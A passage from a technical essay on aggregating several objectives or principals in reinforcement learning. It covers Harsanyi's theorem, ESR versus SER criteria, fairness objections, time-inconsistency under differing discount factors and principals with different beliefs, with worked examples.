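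- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- Independence, as above.
- Continuity: if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some gambles between $p$ and $r$ are better than $q$ and others are worse.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions ranks options by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit.

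The theorem, which goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumes that each individual's preferences satisfy these axioms, that the composite agent's preferences do too, and that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It concludes that the agent's utility for any prospect $p$ is

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

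where $V_i$ is the expected utility of individual $i$ and the constants $c$ and $w_i$ are the same for all prospects. These assumptions allow negative weights. Pitis accepts this on purpose: if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the agent may side against the sociopath. The stronger Pareto principle, which the sale violates, makes every weight positive.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Let $U(a,b)$ be the agent's utility when Ann's utility is $a$ and Ben's is $b$, both between 0 and 1, and set $U(0,0) = 0$.

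1. Compare an even chance of $(a,b)$ or $(0,0)$ with an even chance of $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$. In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of $a$ or 0, and Ben has an even chance of $b$ or 0. Neither cares which gamble the agent picks, so the agent must be indifferent. Since it maximizes expected utility, $\tfrac12 U(a,b) = \tfrac12 U(a,0) + \tfrac12 U(0,b)$, and therefore $U(a,b) = U(a,0) + U(0,b)$.
2. Ann is indifferent between $a$ for certain and a chance $a$ of getting 1. If Ben gets 0 in either case, the agent must be indifferent too, so $U(a,0) = a\,U(1,0)$. In the same way, $U(0,b) = b\,U(0,1)$.
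3. Together, $U(a,b) = a\,U(1,0) + b\,U(0,1)$. This is a weighted sum whose weights are the agent's utilities for giving one of them everything and the other nothing.

Nash welfare fails at the first step under both criteria, for different reasons. With $a = b = 1$, ESR gives the first gamble 0.5 and the second 0, although Ann and Ben are each indifferent between them. SER gives both gambles 0.5, but both outcomes of the second score 0, so its value isn't the average of its outcomes' scores.

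The proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in his own proof without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Later proofs drop the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For example, if the prize always went to either Ann or Ben, their utilities would add up to 1, so weights of 2 and 1 would rank all gambles exactly as weights of 1 and 0 do.

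The same conclusion follows more directly from considering returns. A ranking of distributions over return vectors that satisfies the four axioms is an ESR ranking for some function $u$. If each objective ranks policies only by its expected return, Pareto indifference requires that two policies with the same expected return for every objective tie, as they do under SER. Together, these conditions imply that $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$ depends only on $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$, so $u$ must be a weighted sum of the returns plus a constant.

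*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that has to combine everyone's preferences. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if better informed.) The post defends adding up utilities against the common objection that a "utility monster", someone who gains enormously from every resource, could claim everything. It argues that any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. The sale is an example. SER leads to such a choice only if the agent reconsiders after the toss.

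Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, though, and maximizing a weighted sum can leave one claimant with nothing. With a weight of 0.51 on Ann, she gets the prize every time and Ben's expected return is 0.

### Whether rewards are utilities

So far, Ann and Ben have preferred an even chance of 1 to a certain 0.45. Suppose instead that they are cautious, and each values a return of $v$ at $\sqrt{v}$. The sale then gives each a utility of 0.67 and the coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer the sale. The sum of their utilities is also higher for the sale, at 1.34 against 1. ESR now chooses the sale, while SER, applied to the raw returns, chooses the coin against both their preferences.

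A designer therefore has to know how each objective ranks gambles over its own return to tell which criterion violates the Pareto principle. An ESR rule is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem if it adds up separate functions of each component, each matching that objective's attitude to risk. The sum of logarithms can meet this condition, but the geometric mean cannot. An even chance of (4, 4) or (1, 1) and an even chance of (4, 1) or (1, 4) both give Ann and Ben an even chance of 4 or 1, so each is indifferent between the two gambles whatever their attitude to risk. The sum of logarithms averages $\log 4$ in both cases, but the geometric mean averages 2.5 in the first and 2 in the second.

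Amartya Sen's main objection to Harsanyi rests on the same distinction. The theorem shows that the agent should add up utilities, but these utilities only represent preferences between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of two people who could have either five units of well-being each, or ten and zero. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the equal split has the higher total utility, 4.47 against 3.16. So the theorem is compatible with giving priority to the worse off, as long as the agent dislikes inequality between people exactly as much as each person should dislike risk to their own well-being.

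According to Mongin (1994), Sen asked for a derivation in which individual utilities have a meaning independent of the theorem. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer by starting from a classical utilitarian observer, who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of such utilities. They assume that the observer's ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They argue that it would be strange if Harsanyi had thought these conditions did not apply to utilitarianism.

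Rewards in reinforcement learning often measure something concrete, such as deliveries or kilos of ore. Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum applies to those units only if each objective is risk-neutral in them, so that, for example, five deliveries for certain are as good as an even chance of ten or none.

### A single reward that ranks every policy

Skalse and Abate describe their theorem about scalar rewards as analogous to Harsanyi's. They consider rules that rank policies by their value vectors, so two policies with the same values on every objective must tie. This corresponds to Pareto indifference. A scalar reward ranks policies by an expected sum, which takes the place of the expected-utility axioms. Their result doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's, because policies can produce only some of the conceivable distributions over runs, and there may be infinitely many possible runs.

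The proof relies on values being linear in occupancy measures. If two policies have equal values on all objectives, the rule ranks them equal, so the scalar reward must do so as well. From an interior point of the set of occupancy measures, a small step is possible in every direction within the set's dimensions, so the scalar value must stay constant along any of these directions that leaves every objective's value unchanged. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The published proof cites a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open. This cannot be true of a polytope that includes its corners, but the argument needs only one interior point.

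A reward that reproduced the SER ranking would have to assign the same value $r$ to giving Ann the prize and to giving it to Ben, since both policies score 0. A coin flip between them would then also have expected reward $r$, but SER ranks the coin flip higher.

Making one particular policy optimal is easier than reproducing a whole ranking. Here, a reward of 0 for the sale and −1 for everything else makes the sale the only optimal choice. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that take only permitted actions, given some list of permitted actions for each state. No scalar reward can therefore make a coin toss the only optimal policy, because any reward under which the coin is optimal also makes it optimal to give Ann the prize every time. For the same reason, no such reward makes playing rock, paper and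 scissors with equal probability the only optimal strategy.

A rule that no scalar reward can express may still be coherent. An agent that uses ESR maximizes expected utility, with whole return vectors as the outcomes and $u$ as the utility function. As long as $u$ is finite, the agent satisfies all four axioms, however nonlinear $u$ is. It never strictly prefers a gamble to every possible result of that gamble, and it still ranks its original plan best after some of the uncertainty is resolved.

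Such an agent does need memory, even with a single objective. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, any two reward functions that order all conceivable runs the same way give returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So no reward function on the original states and actions can produce a return equal to the logarithm or square root of the original return for all runs. The telescoping reward described earlier avoids this limit because it also depends on the accumulated reward.

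### The objection from fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that society should satisfy the independence axiom. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates his example. A government can give an indivisible good to person A, or toss a fair coin to decide between A and B. If it is indifferent about who gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two policies. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives B a chance.

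*Fairness and risk attitudes* describes the example using two possible states of the world. The unfair policy gives the good to the first person in both states, while the fair policy gives it to the first person in one state and the second person in the other. The two policies' results are equally good in each state, but Diamond thought the fair policy was better because there is value in giving people a "fair shake".

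In the table at the start of this section, only SER ranks the coin above giving Ann the prize. The weighted sum with equal weights scores both options at 0.5 and ESR scores both at 0, so Diamond's objection applies to ESR as well as to the weighted sum. ESR with Nash welfare favours equal results, which the sale provides, but Diamond was concerned with equal chances.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the prize after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the prize because the agent favours her", so an expected-utility maximizer can prefer the fair toss. A designer could record the toss in the state and add 0.1 to both reward components for the first toss only. With equal weights, tossing the coin would then score 0.6 and giving Ann the prize outright would score 0.5. The agent would have no reason to toss twice. But the designer has to decide what a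 fair chance is worth. *Fairness and risk attitudes* also cautions that it is not obvious how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether this can be done without contradiction.

Ann and Ben could also toss the coin before they build the agent, then give it a weight of 1 on the winner's return and 0 on the loser's. Each would have an expected return of 0.5, and the agent would maximize a weighted sum. The fairness would come from the procedure that creates the agent, and the agent's preferences would remain coherent.

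Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. He argued that if artificial randomization had moral value, some very counterintuitive policies would follow. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent, but they still defend a preference for randomization and work out what it implies. They keep the strong Pareto principle and continuity, and replace independence with two conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if $p$ and $q$ are equally good, then $p$ with probability 1/3 and $q$ with probability 2/3 is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities.
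- Randomization preference: if $p$ and $q$ are equally good for society but some individual prefers $p$ and another prefers $q$, then a fair coin between them is better than either.

They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} V_i V_j + \sum_i b_i V_i$$

which must also increase in every $V_i$ and favour mixtures of equally good points. This is a form of SER. With two objectives, the Nash product $V_1V_2$ qualifies as long as both expectations are positive. With three, the product is no longer quadratic and violates mixture symmetry. For example, (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4. Taking the first with probability 1/3 gives an average of (2, 5/3, 5/3) and a product of 5.56, while taking it with probability 2/3 gives (3, 4/3, 4/3) and a product of 5.33. Epstein and Segal's axioms therefore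 support a preference for fair lotteries, but they do not support Nash welfare in general.

### Why the agent need not toss again

An agent that prefers the coin toss still needs a reason to stop after one toss. Mark Machina, an economist who studied alternatives to expected utility, gave one in 1989 with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright. Her son loses the toss, reminds her that she preferred tossing to giving his sister the treat, and demands another toss. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

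The demand assumes that after the toss, the mother should judge her options as if the toss had never happened. Machina argued that someone who rejects independence has no reason to do this. For such a person, a risk that somebody has borne still matters after it is resolved. Evaluating the rest of the decision in isolation applies the independence axiom to someone who doesn't accept it.

The SER formula from Space Traders, which includes the runs that never reach the current state, gives the same answer for the prize. Suppose Ann has won the toss. The agent compares complete plans, counting the half of the runs in which Ben wins:

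| Plan if Ann wins (Ben keeps the prize if he wins) | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Toss again | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.43 |
| Sell the prize | (0.225, 0.725) | 0.40 |

Keeping to the result is best. Tossing again after either result would leave the averages at (0.5, 0.5), and any fee would make that plan worse.

This defence removes the endless tossing, but it requires the agent to remember or reconstruct chances that someone had and lost. The accumulated reward of (1, 0) does not show whether Ben ever had a chance. The agent also needs a starting point to count from. If Ben lost an unrelated lottery last year, a rule that counts past risks could treat that loss as a reason to favour him now or as the chance he was due. The usual convention in reinforcement learning is to count from the start of a run, which the designer chooses.

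### Geometric averaging

Garrabrant's series of posts *Geometric Rationality* (2022) also gives up independence for the sake of fairness. The geometric expectation of a quantity that takes the value $x_k$ with probability $p_k$ is $\prod_k x_k^{p_k}$, and maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm. One of the posts, *The Geometric Expectation*, uses it to interpret Nash bargaining, which chooses the option with the highest product of the parties' expected utilities. In this interpretation, someone imagines not knowing which party they are and takes the geometric expectation of expected utility over that uncertainty.

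Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in a second argument for adding utilities. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, he imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone, who follows expected utility theory and so takes the ordinary average over identities. Garrabrant's rule combines a geometric average over identities with an ordinary average over chance events. A third possibility is to use the geometric average for both:

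| Average over identities | Average over chance | Coin | Sale | Prize to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Geometric | Geometric | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first row is a weighted sum with equal weights, the second is SER with Nash welfare, and the third ranks options the same way as ESR with the sum of logarithms. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation* notes that maximizing a geometric expectation is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of utility. A geometric average over chance is therefore compatible with expected utility theory, except that the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The conflict arises in the second row, where the agent treats uncertainty about identity differently from other uncertainty.

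One of Garrabrant's arguments for the second row concerns a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California that would suit him far better than either. The following utilities fit the story:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 12 | 24 |

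Without California, the couple would choose Boston. If they have an 80% chance of California, they need to choose a fallback. A Boston fallback gives expected utilities of 2 and 10.6, with a product of 21.2. An Atlanta fallback gives 2.2 and 10, with a product of 22. They choose Atlanta because Bob already does well in the likelier case. This violates independence, since the chance of California is the same under both plans.

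If the offer falls through, someone could try to exploit the couple by charging them a small fee to swap Atlanta for Boston, which they would have preferred had California never been an option. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they follow the plan they would have chosen in advance, and that plan takes account of what Bob stood to gain. This is also Machina's answer. It protects the couple from paying for reversals, but Bob must accept a worse city because of a job he didn't get.

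### Weights that move with the options

A weighted sum ranks Atlanta and Boston the same way whatever the chance of California. Moving from Boston to Atlanta gives Alice 1 unit more and Bob 3 units fewer, so the sum favors Atlanta only if Alice's weight is more than three times Bob's. Pitis calls such aggregation context-free, because the same weights apply in every state and under every policy.

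An SER agent's exchange rate between Alice's and Bob's utilities depends on its average return, because its implied weights are the slopes of the welfare function at that point. When welfare is the product of the two utilities, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is Bob's expected utility divided by Alice's. Without California, the couple's best plan gives a ratio of 5/2, or 2.5. With an 80% chance of California, the ratio is 10/2.2, or about 4.5. This is above 3, so the fallback changes from Boston to Atlanta.

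New options have the same effect. In the prize problem, the agent averages (0.5, 0.5), so the implied weights are equal. If it could also give Ann a larger prize, with a return of (4, 0), the best policy under SER would choose between (4, 0) and (0, 1) with equal probability. The average return would be (2, 0.5), and a unit for Ben would count four times as much as a unit for Ann. Someone who had inferred equal weights from the agent's earlier behaviour would wrongly predict that it now always gives Ann the larger prize.

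The agent ranks average returns the same way in all of these cases. Nash welfare puts (0.5, 0.5) above (0.45, 0.45) whatever else is available, and only the weights that would reproduce the agent's choice change. This change in weights is also why Nash welfare doesn't require a common unit for Ann and Ben. If Ann's returns are four times as large, her weight falls to a quarter of what it was.

A weighted sum requires a common unit, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply. Karni and Weymark (2024) add an impartiality axiom for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The result is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility so that their worst alternative is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities.

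If a designer recalculates these scales for every new set of options, even the ranking can change. With the original options, giving Ann the prize totals 1 and the sale totals 0.9. Once the return of (4, 0) is available, the rescaling divides Ann's numbers by four. Giving her the original prize then totals 0.25 and the sale 0.56, so their order reverses although neither option has changed. To avoid this, the designer has to fix the scales once, over all the outcomes that could become available.

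## Work and play: objectives that discount the future differently

So far, all objectives have shared one discount factor. If their discount factors differ, even an agent that maximizes a weighted sum may never carry out its own plan. Pitis shows this with an agent that either works or plays each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums with equal weights.

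| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from the first day on | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. From the first day, playing on the second day is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and working on it is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. But an agent that replans on the second day compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays again. It does the same every day, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

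The same thing can happen when the objectives reward the same things. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe two people, Constantine and Patience, who get equal enjoyment from everything they share but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. When their discounted values are added, they prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, by 20 to 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they prefer the 15, by 13.35 to 13. Their joint discount function is proportional to $0.5^t + 0.8^t$, and a sum of different exponentials is not an exponential. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), any discount function that isn't exponential can lead to preferences that change as time passes.

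### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that three plausible conditions on a composite agent's preferences cannot all hold if the objectives' discount factors differ. The first two, from Harsanyi's theorem, are that the agent maximizes expected utility and that it is indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective. The third is dynamic consistency, which means that if two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them now the same way it will rank what remains of them after that action.

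The work-and-play agent violates dynamic consistency. It prefers "play for one day, then work" (total 3.20) to "work from the first day" (3.00). Adding a day of play before each plan changes the totals to 3.18 and 3.20, respectively, which reverses the preference.

For the proof, let $\Pi$ be a plan and $a\Pi$ the plan of taking action $a$ first and then following $\Pi$. Objective $i$ values these plans at $V_i(\Pi)$ and

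$$V_i(a\Pi) = r_i + \gamma_i V_i(\Pi)$$

where $r_i$ is its reward for the action and $\gamma_i$ its discount factor.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility is a weighted sum, $V(\Pi) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(\Pi)$.
2. By dynamic consistency, $V(a\Pi)$ and $V(\Pi)$ rank all continuations, including gambles between them, in the same order. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking differ only in zero point and unit, so $V(a\Pi) = r + \gamma V(\Pi)$ for some constants $r$ and $\gamma > 0$.
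3. Writing out both sides of this equation with the weighted sum from step 1 and collecting the terms that depend on $\Pi$ gives

$$\sum_i w_i(\gamma_i - \gamma)\,V_i(\Pi) = \text{constant for every } \Pi$$

With two objectives, this equation confines the value vectors of all plans to a line unless both coefficients are zero. The table includes (0, 3), (0.5, 2.7) and (0.75, 2.43), which are not on one line, so both coefficients must be zero. With more objectives, the equation confines the value vectors to a plane or hyperplane unless all the coefficients are zero. So if the value vectors do not all lie in one plane or hyperplane, $w_i(\gamma_i - \gamma) = 0$ for every objective, which means that each objective either has the discount factor $\gamma$ or has zero weight.

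Jackson and Yariv had reached a similar conclusion for people who share a stream of consumption. If these people have different discount factors, every method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences must be either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning that it follows only one person's preferences.

Step 2 also assumes that $V$ is the same function before and after the action, meaning that the agent's preferences about the future depend on its current state and not on how it got there. Pitis's repair drops this assumption.

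### Weights that drift

Suppose the agent judges every plan by its total value as seen from the first day. After $t$ days, the rewards already received are fixed, and what remains to be maximized is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i^t\,V_i(\Pi)$$

An agent that multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor after every step therefore never wants to change its original plan. Divided by their sum, the weights after $t$ steps are

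$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j^t}$$

For the work-and-play agent they develop as follows:

| Days passed | Weight on play | Weight on work | Score for playing today | Score for working today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.118 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.285 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works from the second day on. For each objective, it has to remember only one extra number, the product of the discount factors so far. If these factors are constant, it only has to keep track of the time step. Unlike an agent with a nonlinear welfare function, it doesn't have to remember the rewards it has collected.

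The ratio of play's weight to work's is multiplied by 5/9 every day, so the objective that is discounted more slowly always outweighs the other eventually. Even if the reward for play were 50 a day, a hundred times as much as before, the agent would play for nine days and then work forever.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how hard it is to compute such plans. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it, which costs each of them $1 million in place of that year's earnings and brings each $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. In millions of dollars, the plans are worth:

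| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan waits exactly two years. An agent that plans afresh every year always wants to wait two more, so it never expands. An agent without memory can do a little better by choosing at random. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, the expected total is 13.67. (The published text assigns the 1/4 to the other action, which would give 13.25.)

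To find the best plan in general, Bahmani and colleagues first compute the policy that is best for the most patient principal, breaking ties in favor of the next most patient. They then find the step after which no departure from this policy can increase the total, and work backwards from there. The resulting plan needs no randomness and depends only on the state and the number of steps taken. Computing it takes polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. With factors of 10/19 and 11/21, for instance, it can take 762 steps before the plan follows the more patient principal's preference. Restricting the agent to policies that don't depend on the time makes the problem harder. Deciding whether such a policy can reach a given total is NP-hard.

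An experiment with a single objective also suggests that letting the policy change over time is useful. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a method that does this under non-exponential discounting reached high returns faster than an earlier method that forces the policy to be stationary.

### Principals with different beliefs

Weights can also shift because the people an agent serves disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

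If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that sees the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that every such robot, even one that breaks ties by colour, gives Alice or Bob a lower expected utility than the bet does.

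The correct weights follow from writing out what each person expects at the start. A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes $\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$ for some weights, where $\mathbb{E}_j$ is the average under person $j$'s own beliefs. This average splits into one term for each observation $o$ the robot might make:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_j[U_j] = \sum_o \sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\;\mathbb{E}_j[U_j \mid o]$$

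The robot can choose its action separately for each observation, so once it has seen $o$, it should maximize the inner sum, in which person $j$'s weight is $w_j P_j(o)$. A person's weight grows relative to the others' if that person gave the observation a higher probability than they did. If everyone has the same beliefs, the factors $P_j(o)$ are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

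Milder disagreements shift the weights more slowly. Suppose the robot sees two independent clues, each red or green, before it cuts the cake. Alice assigns red a probability of 0.6 each time, and Bob assigns it 0.4. They start with equal weights, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight exceeds 2/3.

| Clues | Probability according to Alice | Probability according to Bob | Alice's weight afterwards | Best division |
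|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.69 | All to Alice |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Half each |
| Green, green | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.31 | All to Bob |

Each of them expects $0.36 \times 30 + 0.48 \times 20 = 20.4$, slightly more than the 20 from always splitting.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, applied the rule to an agent that moves on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach another goal and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, the first principal's weight had grown by a factor of $1/0.8^8 \approx 6$ relative to the second's, and the agent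 turned towards the first principal's goal.

In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero. Desai and colleagues recognize that a principal who expects nothing further from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would accept such an agent, because they often prefer a fair result to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. The reviewer also pointed out that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

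The drift in Pitis's repair is a special case of this rule if a discount factor represents a belief about survival. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob discounts the future, but Alice thinks each day has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and Bob thinks the chance is 90%. Their expected totals are then discounted sums with factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Alice initially assigns a probability of $0.5^t$ to there being at least $t$ more days, and Bob assigns $0.9^t$. Pitis's agent multiplies their weights by these same factors after $t$ days.

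### Imposing common beliefs or a common discount factor

The cake bet appeals to Alice and Bob only because they disagree about the colour. Suppose an outsider believes the cake is red with probability $q$. By the outsider's estimate, the bet gives Alice an expected 30$q$ and Bob 30(1 − $q$), a total of 30, whereas splitting the cake gives a total of 40. So an outsider who values their utilities equally would advise against the bet whatever $q$ is.

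Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) mentions a standard example, a duel that both parties want to fight because each expects to win. Spurious unanimity can occur even when people share some beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who consider the same set of probabilities possible but agree on a policy only because their disagreements cancel out.

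The alternative is an agent with one set of probabilities for everyone. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts, Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that if people's beliefs differ, such an agent can respect all their unanimous preferences only by following a dictator. Critch and Russell's robot avoids dictatorship because it judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. To avoid dictatorship, an agent with one set of probabilities has to overrule some unanimous preferences, but the cake and duel examples suggest that some of them should be overruled.

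Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If a disagreement comes from missing information, it makes sense to share that information before building the agent.

This argument for common probabilities applies only partly to discount factors. Evidence can show that a discount factor is wrong if it expresses a risk that the run will end, but not if it expresses impatience, because then there is no fact for the parties to discover.

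A common discount factor would restore consistency, but it can change the decision. With equal weights and any common factor, the work-and-play agent compares 0.5 for playing with 0.3 for working every day, so it plans to play forever and does. The work objective's higher discount factor no longer affects the choice. If a designer raised the weight on work, the agent would still either always work or always play, except in a tie, and would never have a reason to play first and work later.

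Some economists nevertheless defend a single discount rate for society. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, replace the standard Pareto principle with an axiom they call consensus Pareto. Together with anonymity and continuity, this axiom leads society to choose its rate by a generalized form of median voting.

### Whether the agent must keep to its plan

One argument for dynamic consistency is that others can exploit an agent that lacks it. Suppose the work-and-play agent has booked the second day for play. On the first day it would pay a small fee to change the booking to work, since it values work at 0.27 and play at 0.25. On the second day it would pay again to change it back, since it now values play at 0.5 and work at 0.3. It ends up with its original booking and has paid two fees.

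However, an agent that keeps to its plan treats its starting date as special. After five days, work has 95% of the weight only because the agent began counting five days ago. If its owner restarted it with equal weights, it would take another day off.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, clarify the dispute by separating three properties of preferences:

- Time consistency: the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
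- Time invariance: the agent ranks future streams of rewards in the same way on every date.
- Stationarity: today's ranking of two streams stays the same if the agent puts the same reward in front of both.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A weighted sum of objectives with different discount factors is not stationary, so it can be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. The agent that replans every day is time-invariant, and the agent with drifting weights is time-consistent. Millner and Heal derive the same formula for the drifting weights as Pitis does, and argue that Jackson and Yariv's theorem shows that time inconsistency is unavoidable only because it assumes time invariance.

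Their criticism also applies to Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, in which subjects chose streams of payments for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and Jackson and Yariv classed fewer than 2% as time-consistent. But the subjects made only one-off choices between fixed streams. Millner and Heal point out that such choices test stationarity, and that testing time consistency would require asking the same person again after the first payment.

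To show why time consistency can matter more than time invariance, they describe twins who inherit a fortune at age 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would divide what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because the date of the inheritance is a natural starting point and Ada has already benefited from her share. A time-consistent planner counts that benefit and lets Bertha keep her savings.

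Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of how successive generations would manage a nation's oil, because the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract and nothing binds them to the weights their predecessors used. This is a prediction about politics, and they do not claim that it is the right way to treat future generations.

An agent that cannot commit to its later choices could still anticipate them, and choose the best action today given what it will want to do later. Robert Strotz proposed this in 1956 as consistent planning, and *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) applies it to groups with different discount rates. Consistent planning prevents the agent from making plans it won't follow, but it doesn't always improve the result. In the hotel example, waiting is better than expanding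 this year no matter when the agent would expand later, so an agent that plans this way never expands.

Requiring everyone's consent to a change of plan works better in these examples. *Discounting under disagreement* shows that a group's consumption plans can be stable under this rule even if they are not time-consistent, because no proposed change would win everyone's agreement. On the second day, the work-and-play agent would prefer to replace work with play, but doing so would reduce the value of the work objective, so the agent goes to work if no objective may be made worse by a change of plan.

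## Neural-network policies: robots, resource allocation and language models

In most of the examples so far, a table could hold one entry for every state and action. A robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds has far too many states for a table, so researchers use a neural network, a function with adjustable parameters that takes the state as input and outputs an action. They often add the objectives' weights as another input so that one network can serve users with different priorities.

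### What a limited network cannot mix

If every stochastic policy is available, weighted sums can reach the whole front of average returns, but a network represents only some of those policies. Suppose the three-slot taxi's network receives the current neighbourhood as its only input and so can't take the time into account. It gives a ride in A with probability $p$ and always gives rides in B. Its average return is

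$$(p + p^2 + p^3,\ \ 2 - p - p^2)$$

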